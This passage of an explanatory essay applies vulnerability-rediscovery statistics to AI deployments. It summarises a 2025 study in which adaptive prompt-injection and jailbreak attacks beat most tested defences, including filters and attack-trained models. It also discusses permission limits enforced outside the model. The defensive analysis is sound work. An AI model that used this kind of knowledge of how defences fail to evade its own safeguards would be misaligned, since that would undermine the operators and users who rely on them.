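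*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tested Rescorla's claims with better data. Ozment used the source-code history of the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 to date the introduction and repair of each flaw. People found 39 flaws in 30 months. Two of ten statistical models fitted the data, with estimates of about 4 and 11 remaining flaws. Ozment cautioned that other models might also fit without implying depletion. Later work with Stuart Schechter found that depletion began later and was slower than these models had suggested, but that reports of flaws in the old code did decline.

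Ozment also looked for duplicates in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.69 per cent) had at least two independent finders. That rate is too high to ignore, but too low to meet Rescorla's condition unless secret attacks do at least 12 times as much damage as public ones. The figure counts only honest people who reported a flaw before Microsoft released a repair, so the chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life must have been higher.

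Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) takes a third position, arguing that intensive work on a particular program, such as Chrome or OpenSSL, can remove most of its flaws, but that people write new code faster than researchers can fix it. Defenders should therefore concentrate on software many people depend on. For AI deployments, this would favour fixing a widely used harness over thousands of separate sets of instructions and tools, though each company would still have to look after its own.

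In Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, two managers at HackerOne argue that AI has settled the dispute in favour of density. They use a formula for two equally thorough searches, with all the finds from the first removed before the second begins. If each search finds the same share of the remaining flaws, and the searches find *n₁* and *n₂*, then:

original number of flaws = *n₁*² / (*n₁* − *n₂*)

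Finding 80 flaws and then 60 implies 320 flaws at the start, because each search removes a quarter of what is left. Finding 800 and then 720 implies 8,000, because each search removes only a tenth. Aggarwal and Singh made up these numbers to show how a better search method could reveal a much larger supply of flaws. Like the Lincoln–Petersen formula, this calculation tends to underestimate the total when some flaws are easier to find than others.

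A defender can still use the method to check whether repairs are helping. If the second search finds nearly as many flaws as the first, repairing them one at a time will make the system safer only slowly. Removing 90 per cent of the flaws would take 22 rounds if each round removed a tenth of those remaining, compared with about eight if each removed a quarter.

### Removing a whole class

When flaws are dense, a repair that removes many at once is worth more than a series of single repairs. Schneier made this point in 2014, and Aggarwal and Singh recommend treating clusters of similar flaws as design defects. Suppose 30 of the 100 rare flaws arise because the deployment never checks claims of authority. By the Laplace estimate, five attackers would find about 18 of those 30. A single check that blocked all 30 would therefore prevent more discoveries than repairing all ten common flaws. Defenders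 who count reports by flaw would miss this, since each of the 30 has only one finder.

In practice, the check may be hard to write. Mao and colleagues aimed patches at the conditions behind each attack family, but about a third of the old attacks still worked. Many other defences try to block a class of attack by learning from examples, which are often already known attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after testing against fixed sets of old attacks or automated methods not designed for their defence. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know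 whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Results of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or rearranged instructions | 3 | More than 95% succeeded |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% succeeded |
| A separate filter | 4 | 71% succeeded against one filter, more than 90% against the others |
| A hidden test for injected instructions | 2 | 95% succeeded against one defence when the attacker knew its design; the attacker got past the other in every trial |

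The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different tasks for different defences. But the results show that blocking known attacks is a poor substitute for removing the weakness behind them. One model trained on examples of attacks resisted 98 per cent of a fixed set, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time. The same kinds of attack worked with and without defences based on extra instructions, so attackers did not have to switch to another kind.

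Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset of the scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100 per cent of the time. A repair list based only on what automated attackers find would therefore leave out weaknesses that people can exploit.

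Filters can still be useful because, as Nasr and colleagues note, they stop some unsophisticated attackers, who may be the most numerous. Fixing common weaknesses first makes sense for the same reason, as long as the defender doesn't mistake fewer successful attacks for safety against a determined attacker.

Later results support the paper's argument that training works better when the attacker keeps adapting throughout. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way against GPT-Red, and the model resisted most new attacks. By contrast, existing general defences only modestly reduced the number of vulnerabilities that ASPIRE found.

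Another approach is to limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. Suppose half of the harmful outcomes in the example require the agent to send data outside the company. Removing that permission would prevent those outcomes whether the attacker used a common flaw, a rare one or one that nobody had reported. The defender wouldn't need to predict or recognise the attack, but would need to enforce the limit outside the model, where a persuasive message can't change it.

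Such limits also make agents less useful. A coding agent without network access can't send a stolen password to an attacker, but it also can't download the software libraries it needs. The company could allow downloads only from a short list of approved sites, which would leave fewer ways to send data out. Asking the user to approve each connection would be more flexible, but Trend Micro found that users may be unable to judge the risks coding agents ask them to approve.
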